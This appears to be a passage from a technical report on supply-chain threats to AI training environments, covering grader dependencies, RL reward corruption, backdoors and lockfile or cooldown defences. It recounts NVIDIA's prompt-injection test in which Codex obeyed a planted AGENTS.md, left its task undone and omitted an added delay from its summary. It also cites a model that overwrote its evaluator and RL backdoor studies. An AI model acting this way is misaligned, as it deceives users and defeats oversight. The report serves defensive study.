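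Accidents also show how sensitive graders are to problems with their dependencies. The AI company Poolside, in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), describes faults it had to repair before relying on public benchmarks. Unpinned dependencies had changed over time and broken builds or tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Verified. Some graders also hit download limits at outside registries. Poolside uses each project's own unit tests as the reward when it trains on coding tasks, so an update that broke those tests would give correct work a reward of 0.

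Math graders can be just as sensitive. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and recorded 307,420 verdicts from four answer checkers. Their acceptance rates for the rewritten answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Many rejections were over trivial differences, such as a period at the end. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. These differences came from settings, but a new release can change the defaults. Xin also had to pin the version of ANTLR4, a parsing package, because different versions behaved differently.

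One of the four checkers accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference. It therefore rejected off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them when it was 10,000 or above. Someone testing it only on small numbers would have found nothing wrong. Changing a single number in a comparison library could have the same effect, and a reviewer might mistake the change for routine maintenance.

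### Steering the model through its files

Coding agents commonly read instruction files that explain a project's conventions, and trust them. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security team exploited this trust in a test of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The team asked the agent to change the greeting in a small program that used a malicious library the team had written. During the build, the library detected that it was running in Codex's environment and wrote its own instruction file. The agent followed that file, leaving the greeting unchanged, adding a five-minute delay to the program, and omitting the delay from its summary of the change.

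The agent had no internet access, and the attack didn't need any, because the setup script had already installed the library.

NVIDIA reported the problem on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to the risk posed by a compromised dependency and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, since a malicious dependency can already run its own code.

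In a training environment, the attack could also change what the model learns, because the model is trained on its scored attempts in the sandbox. NVIDIA's instructions made the agent neglect its task, so a grader would normally have failed the attempt. If every rollout in a group obeyed the same planted instruction, comparing them with one another would do little to reinforce the planted behavior. Training would reinforce it mainly if the rollouts that showed it passed more often than the others, which a package could cause by changing the task or the score.

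### One false pass in a group of eight

The method described earlier subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Many training algorithms then divide the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the normalized advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a rollout:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

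In the earlier example of 2 passes in 8 rollouts, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

Now suppose a subverted grader passes one of the failing rollouts because its code has a trait the attacker chose, such as using a particular library. The average rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484.

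| Rollouts | Advantage with correct scores | Advantage with one false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two genuine passes | +1.73 each | +1.29 each |
| One failure with the trait | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other failures | −0.58 each | −0.77 each |

Training now encourages the failed attempt, including the trait, as strongly as it encourages each correct solution. The correct solutions also lose a quarter of their weight.

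A false pass has an even larger effect on a task that the model can't solve yet. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the grader wrongly passes one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the others get −0.38, and no correct solution is reinforced alongside it.

Other algorithms give different numbers but move the rollout's advantage in the same direction. Poolside compares each reward with the average of the other rollouts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the eight rollouts were equally long, the false pass in the table would raise that rollout's advantage from −0.29 to +0.71.

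The change would be hard to detect from the average reward. If the grader altered 1% of all rollouts in this way, the average would rise by 0.01, for example from 0.25 to 0.26. With 256 independent rollouts in a training step and a true pass rate of 25%, chance alone typically moves the step's average by about 0.03. Averaging over many steps would reduce that variation, but the average also rises when the model improves.

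### Training tolerates many random errors

An attacker who altered scores at random would need to alter many of them. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. For a chosen share of rollout groups, they reversed every test result, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They then evaluated the trained models on 90 other problems using correct scores.

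Without errors, the average score was 0.890. It stayed within about 1 percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was 2 points lower at 30%, and fell substantially at 40% and above. These are averages over a few runs, and the researchers caution that the true losses could be larger.

Much of this tolerance follows from simple arithmetic. Reversing all the scores in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a random 20% of groups, the average signal still points the right way, with 60% of its original strength (80% correct minus 20% reversed).

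Errors in individual rollouts did more harm than errors in whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual rollouts, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed 10% of whole groups and 0.900 with no errors. Only two runs tested errors in individual rollouts, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived a condition for learning from a grader that makes random errors. They defined J as the share of correct solutions that pass minus the share of incorrect ones that pass. If J is above zero, the errors slow learning but the model still improves. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same turning point at zero.

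In practice, a slower model may never catch up within the training budget. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, reports scores from the Rad experiments at J = 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false failures, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Tolerance of incorrect rewards also varies between models. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a math test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, only about 4 points below its score with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

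*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes studies that reported models learning well from data in which every answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang found that many of those "wrong" answers were correct. Models trained on truly wrong answers did 8–10% worse on math than models trained on clean data. In a database-query task, human labeling errors lowered performance by 5–12%. Gupta and Joshi point out that the wrong math answers weren't random, because they followed the model's own mistakes.

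### Errors with a pattern

The subverted grader in the example can teach the model to produce a trait if all the false passes go to rollouts with that trait. J doesn't capture this risk because it doesn't account for how errors relate to what the model writes. If 25% of rollouts deserve to pass and the grader falsely passes 1% of all rollouts, it passes 1 in 75 of the failures and J is 0.987, which is almost perfect.

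Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, and introduced one kind of grader error at a time. The true answers were easy to compute, so the researchers could track the models' real accuracy throughout.

| Error in the grader | Effect on real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false passes or false failures, at rates of 20% and 50% | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
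| Fails correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
| Fails every answer in English | A longer delay, until the model finds a way around the rule |
| Passes answers that are roughly right | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

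Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The effects differed so much because the model learned more than the word itself. It put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct reasoning, but with the "python" error it wrote code, made up the output and gave that as its answer.

Traits that were common before training and tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse. Rare traits that tended to appear in wrong answers usually died out before they could do harm. Traits that tended to appear in correct answers spread along with those answers.

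The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how well the models turned out. When Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept rough answers on only one side of the true value, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. The one-sided rule probably taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

False passes have little effect if the model can't learn to produce them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which leaky tests, which let some incorrect programs through, raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. In a different experiment, a model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

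If only some of an environment's images contained the bad package, the correct graders in the others would limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues tested a similar case by switching between a faulty grader and a correct one. When they used the correct grader at one step in ten, training was delayed instead of plateauing early. Preventing collapse required the correct grader at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trait the faulty grader rewarded, so an attacker who wanted that trait rather than a ruined model would still have succeeded.

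These experiments don't show whether the 1% attack would work. Their faulty graders rewarded the trait wherever it appeared, so false passes multiplied as the model learned. With rough answers, the grader was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. A developer would probably notice such a sudden jump in reward. An attacker could avoid this by limiting the number of false passes, but that would weaken the push toward the trait. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the model didn't learn to use a trigger that earned a false pass only half the time.

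The models were also small and the tasks short. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and the models rarely exceeded 32 billion parameters. None of the studies trained an agent on long tasks with a faulty grader, the case closest to a modern coding environment.

### Planting a backdoor while the grader stays correct

An attacker may prefer a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered only by a particular signal. Ordinary tests don't contain the signal, so the model would pass them. In several experiments, researchers have planted backdoors without changing the reward calculation.

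Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, worked with classical reinforcement learning, in which small neural networks learn to play Atari games. Developers often train such players against opponents that they download. Liu and colleagues built a malicious opponent that could only make legal moves:

1. Now and then, with a probability set at 3% in the main tests, the opponent stood still for four time steps. This was the signal.
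2. It watched whether the player in training responded with a sequence of moves that the attacker had chosen.
3. If the player did, the opponent started to lose on purpose. The game then gave the player real points, and the player learned to repeat the response.

The paper's ICML abstract reports a peak success rate above 90%, but only one of the twelve main combinations of game and training method exceeded 90%. Success rates ranged from 31.4% in Pong to 91.3% in Boxing. In that Boxing case, the player's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent gave the signal for 30% of the game.

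Liu and colleagues argue that developers would struggle to notice the attack during training, but their own figures suggest that this depends on the setup. In one version of Pong, the player's average score without the signal was 15.3 after the attack and 18.9 after clean training. A developer with a clean run for comparison might have noticed the difference.

The opponent is part of the player's environment, much as tools or simulated users are part of a language model's. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) applies the same idea to simulators used to train robots. A malicious simulator planted a backdoor while separate code calculated the rewards, and the backdoor carried over to real robots.

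*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in language models by changing some of the training tasks, without changing the grader. It added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, in which a model that refused a harmful request also lost the reward for an ordinary problem. After training on math, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 67.1% of test requests that carried a hidden signal, compared with 15.6% for the same model trained on clean data. Its safety score without the signal and its math score were almost unchanged. A package that loads or formats tasks could in principle insert such prompts, and someone inspecting the grader would find nothing wrong.

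Later clean training may not remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues continued training one of their players against normal opponents for 128,000 steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a similar test on a language-model agent that had learned a backdoor from poisoned examples. Reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks made the agent better at its job but left the backdoor in place. The signal never appeared in those tasks, and the grader checked only whether the agent completed them, so the hidden behavior never reduced the agent's reward.

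## What do version pins, hashes and lockfiles guarantee?

Version pins, hashes and lockfiles restrict which files an installer will accept, but they don't require anyone to check whether the code is safe. How well they protect a training environment depends on how much of it they cover and on which files the registry was serving when someone created them.

### One dependency written four ways

The Harbor grader described earlier needs pytest, which in turn needs iniconfig, packaging, pluggy and pygments. A requirements file, the plain list that pip reads, could ask for pytest in four ways:

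| Requirements file | What pip accepts |
|---|---|
| `pytest` | The newest versions of all five packages that fit together |
| `pytest==8.4.1` | Any suitable file that the registry offers as pytest 8.4.1, plus the newest versions of the other four that fit |
| `pytest==8.4.1 --hash=sha256:…` | Nothing; pip stops with an error because the other four packages have no hashes |
| All five packages, each with an exact version and a hash | Only files whose hashes are in the list |

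The version pin in the second row is weaker than it looks. PyPI stops publishers from replacing a file with another of the same name, a rule Stufft (2015) announced in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*. But one release can contain several files, such as wheels for different processors, and until July 2026 publishers could add files to old releases. Someone with a stolen token could have added a malicious wheel to a version that people had trusted for years. Pip would have chosen the new wheel if it matched the machine more closely than the existing ones.

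PyPI now rejects new files once a release is 14 days old. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (PyPI, 2026) reports no known cases of attackers adding files to older releases, and suggests they hadn't noticed that they could. It also advises users not to rely on the new rule yet, because PyPI has not formally defined when a release is closed.

A hash protects against added files on any registry, including during those first 14 days. It would also solve the problem in the Northlab example, where two registries offer a package with the same name and version, because only the file with the recorded hash would install.

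The error in the third row is deliberate. According to PyPA's *Secure installs*, part of the documentation by the group that maintains pip, a single hash in the file makes hashes compulsory for every package, including transitive dependencies. Otherwise an attacker could use whichever package had no hash. Pip's hash-checking mode has some further rules:

- Each package needs an exact version, or a web address or file path.
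- The hash must be in the user's own file. PyPI supplies hashes with its download links, but anyone who could alter a file on the server might be able to alter those too.
- Weak hash types such as MD5 and SHA-1 don't count.
- A package may have several hashes, so that one list can cover wheels for different machines.

The `--require-hashes` option turns on pip's hash-checking mode even if the requirements file contains no hashes, so installation fails if someone forgot to add them. Version 26.2 of pip added `--no-require-hashes`, which turns the mode off so that pip checks only the hashes that are present.

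By default, uv is less strict. Its source code shows that it checks any hashes it finds and ignores missing ones, unless the user adds `--require-hashes`. Given the file in the third row, uv would check pytest and install the other four packages unchecked. Harbor's grader uses uv, so anyone who adds a hash for pytest alone would get no error about the other four.

### Making a complete list

Writing a complete list of dependencies by hand is impractical for all but the smallest projects. Willison (2026) asked pip to lock two packages and got a 519-line file. PyPI recommends several tools that generate these lists, including `uv lock`, `pip-compile --generate-hashes` and pipenv.

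Many projects instead use the output of `pip freeze`, which looks similar to a hash-locked lockfile but lists only the name and version of every package in an existing installation. For the grader, that would fix the versions of all five packages, which is better than pinning pytest alone. But PyPI warns that the output contains no hashes, so it doesn't identify the exact files. And if the installation already includes a malicious version, `pip freeze` will list that version.

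Python tools have traditionally used their own lockfile formats. *PEP 751*, accepted in April 2025, introduced a shared one called `pylock.toml`. PyPA's current *pylock.toml Specification* requires at least one hash for every downloaded archive and an exact commit ID for code taken directly from git, but neither for a local folder.

An installer that follows the specification doesn't choose versions. For each package it does the following:

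1. It checks whether the package applies to this machine and Python version.
2. It selects a suitable file from those in the lockfile, without asking the registry what else is available.
3. It downloads the file and compares its size and hash with the recorded values.
4. It installs the file, or builds it first if it is source code.

Pip 26.1 can install from a `pylock.toml` file, but PyPA's *Announcement* of that release calls the feature experimental and warns that a later version may remove it. The pip manual distributed by Debian says a lock is guaranteed to work only on the Python version and platform that created it, so a lock made on a Mac may not work in a Linux container. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* warns that pip can install packages that are not in the lock unless the user sets an extra option. For now, a requirements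 file with complete hashes, installed with `--require-hashes`, is the safer choice for anyone building images with pip.

### The same bytes, good or bad

If an installation from a lockfile with hashes succeeds, every file the lockfile covers is byte-for-byte identical to the one recorded when the lockfile was created. A matching hash guarantees nothing else, so if the recorded file was malicious, the installer will accept only that malicious file.

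The attacks described earlier show how much depends on the date:

| Attack | Lock made before the bad release | Lock made while the bad release was available |
|---|---|---|
| xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Keeps an earlier version, provided the lock covers system packages | Records the backdoored file, whose hash matches the official release |
| torchtriton | Rejects the fake, because its hash differs from the genuine file's | May record the fake |
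| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Keeps an earlier version | May record a malicious version |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Keeps an earlier version | May record the malicious version |

Some evidence supports the left-hand column, since LiteLLM's official container image, which pinned its dependencies, was unaffected by the March attack. The torchtriton case supports it less clearly, because people who install nightly builds want a new version every day. They would have had to generate a new lockfile each time, and any lockfile generated during the attack could have recorded the fake package.

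Installing from a lockfile that lists a malicious file usually fails once the registry removes the file, because the installer can't download it. The operator can then see that something is wrong. But an image built earlier still contains the file, and a local cache or private copy may still supply it.

Creating a lockfile can expose a machine to malicious code. To find out what a source package depends on, pip may have to run the package's build program, as Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*. A malicious package could therefore steal credentials from the machine, even if someone later rejects the lockfile. That machine should not hold credentials for anything important.

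### What the lockfile doesn't cover

A Python lockfile covers only part of a training environment. New code can enter through five other routes while the lockfile stays the same or looks correct.

When pip installs a source distribution, it normally creates a temporary environment and downloads the tools needed to build the package. The package specifies those tools, often without fixing their versions. Under the `pylock.toml` standard, installers build such packages, but the standard has no field for locking the tools. Some users limited the tools' versions with a constraints file, a separate list of permitted versions. That stopped working in pip 26.2, according to PyPA's *Announcement* (2026), and they now need the option `--build-constraint` instead. It is simpler to refuse source distributions with `--only-binary :all:`, but this rules out packages that have no suitable wheel.

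A Python lockfile doesn't list the system packages that the Django image installs from Ubuntu's servers. A backdoored liblzma installed this way could reach a hash-locked grader without failing any hash check.

Package hashes don't protect scripts that a grader downloads separately. Harbor's sample grader fetches uv's installer from a website and runs it immediately, before any package hashes would be checked, so adding hashes for all five Python packages would leave this step unprotected. Nesbitt describes the same weakness in automated workflows, where a component with a fixed version may download a script that its owner can change. The December 2023 attack on the cryptocurrency company Ledger worked in a similar way. Applications contained a small loader that fetched the newest version of Ledger's library whenever they ran, so they received the malicious version without any developer rebuilding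 or approving anything. A grader's builders can avoid the unchecked download by putting uv in the image, or by saving the installer script's hash and checking it before each run.

The owner of a git tag or container tag can point it at something else, and the March attack on LiteLLM began this way. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attackers rewrote the git tags of trivy-action, a component that runs the Trivy scanner in GitHub workflows. PyPI blames a movable reference to this component for the compromise of both LiteLLM and `telnyx`. Snyk adds that LiteLLM's pipeline had a second gap because it installed Trivy from a system package server without pinning the version.

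A container tag with a full version number, such as `v1.107.0` in the October attack, looks like a version pin but can be moved to a different image as easily as `latest`. Commit IDs and image digests always refer to the same content.

Services such as GitHub's Dependabot watch for new versions and open pull requests that update the lockfile. If a project accepts these automatically, an attacker's release can enter the lockfile, with a correct hash, before anyone has looked at it. Even a project that reviews every update may execute the new code before the review, by running its tests on the proposed version.

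### How many rollouts could one bad version reach?

The malicious LiteLLM versions in March were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, or 152 minutes. Suppose a company has 1,000 images that install LiteLLM without a version pin, and it rebuilds each image once a day at a random time. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the expected number of infected images is

1,000 × 152 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 106

If the company instead ran 100,000 rollouts a day and each one installed LiteLLM afresh, about 10,600 of them would get a malicious version.

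Both designs would expose about 10,600 rollouts to the malicious code. If 100,000 rollouts a day are spread evenly over 1,000 images, each image serves 100 a day. Each infected image stays in use until its next rebuild a day later, so the 106 infected images would serve about 10,600 rollouts in total. The main difference is that fresh installations become safe as soon as PyPI removes the package, while some stored images would keep running the malicious code for almost another day.

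| How the company installs LiteLLM | Expected effect of a version available for 152 minutes |
|---|---|
| 1,000 images, each rebuilt unpinned once a day | About 106 infected images |
| 1,000 images, each rebuilt unpinned once a week | About 15 infected images |
| 100,000 fresh, unpinned installations a day | About 10,600 infected rollouts |
| One shared lock, refreshed once a day | A 10.6% chance of infecting all 1,000 images |
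| One shared lock, refreshed every 30 days | A 0.35% chance of infecting all 1,000 images |

The last two rows are for a company that rebuilds every image immediately after refreshing the lock. With a daily refresh, the average number of infected images is still 106, because the company has exchanged many small risks for one large one. Refreshing less often lowers the chance of picking up a malicious version, but any version that is picked up stays longer unless somebody intervenes. Both LiteLLM attacks became public within a day, so a company that followed the news could have corrected a shared lock quickly, but it could not have done so for an attack that nobody had noticed.

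These figures also assume that the images are rebuilt at random times. If the company rebuilt all its unpinned images at the same moment every night, either all of them or none would be infected. The October release was available on PyPI for 104 minutes, and using that window would reduce the first and third rows to about 72 images and 7,200 rollouts.

### Waiting before installing

A cooldown is a rule that blocks packages published within the last few days. It gives other people time to find any problem and the registry time to remove the package, but it doesn't examine the code.

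In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff looked at ten prominent supply-chain attacks and found that in eight, the attacker had less than a week before the attack was detected. He concluded that a seven-day cooldown would have prevented most of the harm, according to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026).

Tools have quickly adopted the idea of delaying new releases. Pip 26.1 accepts `--uploaded-prior-to=P3D` (P3D means three days), and uv's equivalent setting is `exclude-newer`. Both also accept a fixed date (Nesbitt, *package managers need to cool down*, 2026). A fixed date helps someone rebuild an old image with the versions that existed at the time, while a number of days always excludes the newest releases. Dependabot waits three days by default, SC Media reported in July (*GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks*,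 2026).

The right length depends on how long an attack goes unnoticed:

| Attack | Time available | Three-day cooldown | Seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| torchtriton | About five days | Fails from about 28 December | Avoids it |
| xz | 34 days until disclosure | Fails | Fails |

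The backdoored version of xz passed through a waiting period of this kind. Debian holds new packages in its unstable edition, usually for 2 to 10 days, before they can move to testing. The backdoored version moved to testing after eight days because nobody had found the backdoor by then.

Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* warns that patient attackers may write malware that does nothing until the cooldown period is over. Tests that look for suspicious behavior would miss it, but it would still have to get past security companies' scans of the code itself.

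Cooldowns can also fail without warning. In May 2026, a contributor to the JavaScript build tool Nx installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old, despite the project's seven-day cooldown. The project had pinned an old version of its package manager, pnpm, which didn't recognize the cooldown setting and ignored it. Credentials stolen through that installation contributed to a malicious release of an Nx product a week later. The latest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognize (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*).

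Training images are prone to the same problem because they often reproduce old software. The Django task uses Python 3.6 with its own copy of pip. Pip 26.1 doesn't run even on Python 3.9, so that image can't use pip's new cooldown setting. Its builders would have to enforce the delay elsewhere, such as on the server that supplies the packages.

The cooldown also has to apply when somebody creates or refreshes the lockfile, because a cooldown that checks only newly selected versions won't remove one that is already locked. Ruby's package manager Bundler, for example, exempts locked versions so that existing projects keep working.

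### Security fixes, and who goes first

The main drawback of a cooldown is that it delays good releases as well as bad ones. PyPI recommends cooldowns but cautions that users sometimes need a new version immediately to fix a vulnerability. It advises combining a cooldown with a scanner that reports known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and a similar service, Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default, and pip users can skip it by setting the period to zero days.

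In a training environment, the urgency of an update depends on the component. A flaw in the software that isolates the sandbox needs a quick fix because the sandbox runs whatever code the model writes, while a new release of pytest can nearly always wait a week.

Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also raises a moral objection, that cooldowns work only because other people install the new version first and suffer the consequences. If everybody waited seven days, he suggests, nobody would get hacked and raise the alarm during that time. He also points out that protection is easy to lose, since a single `pip install litellm` outside the configured project would have been enough to infect a developer in March.

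Woodruff replies that cooldown users mostly depend on security companies, which scan new packages for profit and can find malware without becoming victims. Woodruff cited LiteLLM as an attack that scanners had caught, in a forum thread about Paterson's essay. The example is weaker than he suggests, because users also reported the March malware, which was crashing machines.

His broader argument still holds, because some people will always install new versions immediately, whatever others do. Maintainers can also discover an unauthorized release before it harms anyone, as one commenter pointed out in the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*.

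Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days, notifies its maintainers and lets scanners examine it. This would protect everyone, including people who don't know about cooldowns. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but he thinks instant publication will be hard to take away now that people expect it. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue, so AI developers who want a delay have to set it up themselves.

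### Is pinning futile?

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) question whether version pins reduce exposure to malicious updates at all. They studied npm, and by "pinning" they mean fixing the versions of only a project's direct dependencies, as Harbor's grader does with pytest.

The study reconstructed what npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. It did this once with each project's real settings and once with every direct dependency pinned, assuming that nobody updated the pins during the year. It then counted the floating dependencies. Each of these links gives an attacker a possible way in, because npm would automatically accept a newer version through it.

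Pinning barely changed the average number of floating dependencies, which fell from 432 to 428. Most of a project's packages are transitive dependencies, and other people decide which versions of those are acceptable. The typical GitHub project in the study had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

The effect also depended on the size of the project. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by approximately

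−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(number of packages)

For a project with 50 packages, this comes to −0.19, or about 17% fewer floating dependencies, while for one with 2,000 packages it comes to +0.12, or about 13% more. The effect changes from a decrease to an increase at an estimated 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

Pinning can backfire in npm because npm can install several versions of the same package side by side. When two dependencies accept a range of versions of a package, npm can often find one version that suits both. If a pin rules that version out, npm installs a second copy, which may bring in further dependencies. Python normally allows only one version of each package in an environment, so this problem doesn't arise. He et al. expect pinning direct dependencies to have a small benefit in systems like Python's, but also to cause more conflicts between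 packages.

He et al. support lockfiles for applications, although their paper's title is easy to misread as an argument against them. They recommend that anyone building an application lock all of its dependencies, including the transitive ones, which 44% of the GitHub projects already did. A grader or sandbox image counts as an application because nobody installs it as a component of something else.

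They also simulated attacks on npm's 1,000 most influential packages. When the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update, the average reach of an attack fell by 30%. It fell by 76% if those maintainers could also pin transitive dependencies for everyone downstream, which npm doesn't allow. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed that reviewers would recognize every malicious update immediately, whereas Jia Tan's release of xz got past everyone who handled it for several weeks.

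For an environment that is seldom updated, the study's figures for pins that nobody updated matter more than the crossover. With those pins, the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. An image with a complete lock would probably fall further behind, because its transitive dependencies don't receive fixes either.

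Many of those vulnerabilities are harmless in a sandbox that outsiders can't reach, but the model can run code inside it. If an old flaw in a package lets the model interfere with the grader, training may reward it for doing so. Freezing the grader is still useful because the same code then scores the first and last rollouts of a training run. A reasonable compromise is to keep the lock fixed during a run, check it regularly against published security warnings, and refresh it between runs with a cooldown of about a week on new releases.

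## What do private copies of packages and images add?

Even with a complete lockfile, the installer has to fetch the files, and the build fails if the registry is down or someone has deleted one of them. A company that builds thousands of images therefore has a practical reason to keep its own copies. Those copies also let it choose when new releases reach its graders and sandboxes.

### Four kinds of copy

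Vendoring, the smallest-scale option, means copying dependencies into a project's own folder. Harbor's sample grader, for example, could install pytest and its four dependencies from copies in the task's folder. An internal mirror is a private registry that stores packages for a whole company. A prebuilt container image, named by its digest, includes Python and the system packages as well. A dated archive preserves a whole registry or Linux distribution as it was on a particular day. Debian runs a public one, and a builder who selects 1 February 2024 gets every package as it was that day.

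| Copy | Upstream deletes a file or goes offline | Someone replaces a file | A malicious new version appears | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendored source | Builds continue | No effect | No effect until someone copies it in | The grader's authors, one package at a time |
| Internal mirror | Builds continue with the files already stored | No effect on stored files | Depends on how the mirror gets its packages | A central team |
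| Image named by digest | Builds continue if the company has stored the image | No effect, because different content has a different digest | No effect until the next rebuild | Whoever rebuilds the images |
| Dated archive | Builds continue while the archive is running | No effect if the archive never changes its files | No effect if it appeared after the chosen date | The archive's operator, while users only choose a date |

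Many mirrors fetch a package from PyPI the first time an employee requests it, then keep a copy. Such a mirror would have fetched LiteLLM 1.107.0 for the first person who requested the newest version, and could have kept serving it after PyPI removed it. A mirror limited to approved versions avoids this, but someone has to approve each version.

A digest identifies an image but doesn't store it, so it protects against moved tags but not against deletion. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* explains that a single stolen token let the attacker overwrite trusted tags for the Trivy scanner on Docker Hub, a large public registry of container images. Builds that named an earlier Trivy image by its digest would have kept receiving that image.

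### Copies of the xz backdoor

Any of these copies can also preserve malicious code. An archive of Debian testing from 4 March 2024 would contain a clean xz, while one from 11 March would contain the backdoored 5.6.0. Debian's stable releases have older packages, and *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024) reported that none was known to be affected. *ISO images with malicious code* (Debian, 2024), a mailing-list message from April, reported that the available weekly installation image for testing still contained version 5.6.0, apparently because newer builds had been failing since early March.

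The backdoor stayed in container images for much longer. In August 2025, more than 16 months after Freund's warning, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported that Docker Hub still offered more than 35 infected images. Binarly, a security company, had collected almost 15 terabytes of images to improve a tool that finds leaked secrets. It also used these images to test its malware detection, which looks for the IFUNC technique the xz backdoor used, and found 12 infected Debian base images, ten with tags dated 11 March 2024 and two with no tag.

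Binarly then looked for images that other people had built on top of those 12. Docker offers no way to find the images built on a given base, and Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, so Binarly wrote a script to check a hand-compiled list of repositories. The script found about two dozen more infected images. Four of the infected tags were the newest in their repositories, including one for an image called `sectools`. Another infected image was for running GitHub workflows, which often require access tokens.

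The real total is probably higher. Binarly checked only images built directly on the infected ones, and only those from Debian, which keeps its old images on Docker Hub. It did not examine Fedora or openSUSE images.

In *Docker Hub Debian image contains CVE-2024-3094 backdoor*, Haruyama (2025) asked Debian on Binarly's behalf to remove the ten tagged images. Debian's cloud team answered that other people maintained the images, and those maintainers decided to leave them in place. One maintainer, Tianon Gravi, called the ways to attack through the images "wafer thin" in a statement quoted in It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub*. Gravi added that the images were extremely old and came from Debian's development editions, which nobody should have used in production even when they were new. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load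 of potentially malicious images* reports that Debian regards them as "historical artifacts".

Binarly partly agreed, because an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a container running sshd. Few training sandboxes run sshd. But a build file that names one of these images by its digest would still receive the backdoor, and the digest check would pass. If the maintainers had deleted the images, the build would have failed and somebody would probably have asked why. Researchers who need the old images could get them from a separate archive.

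Deleting an image from a public registry doesn't remove private copies of it. After the Trivy attack, Docker warned that mirrors and caches might still hold the three malicious images. A company that keeps its own copies has to remove bad versions itself.

### Which missing security fixes matter offline?

Old copies also lack later security fixes. A frozen image doesn't receive the fixes that Ubuntu and Debian issue for their stable releases, so known vulnerabilities accumulate in its system packages, as they do in packages pinned to old versions.

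Many of these flaws are harmless in a short-lived sandbox with no network connection. A bug that lets strangers crash a web server, for example, makes no difference there.

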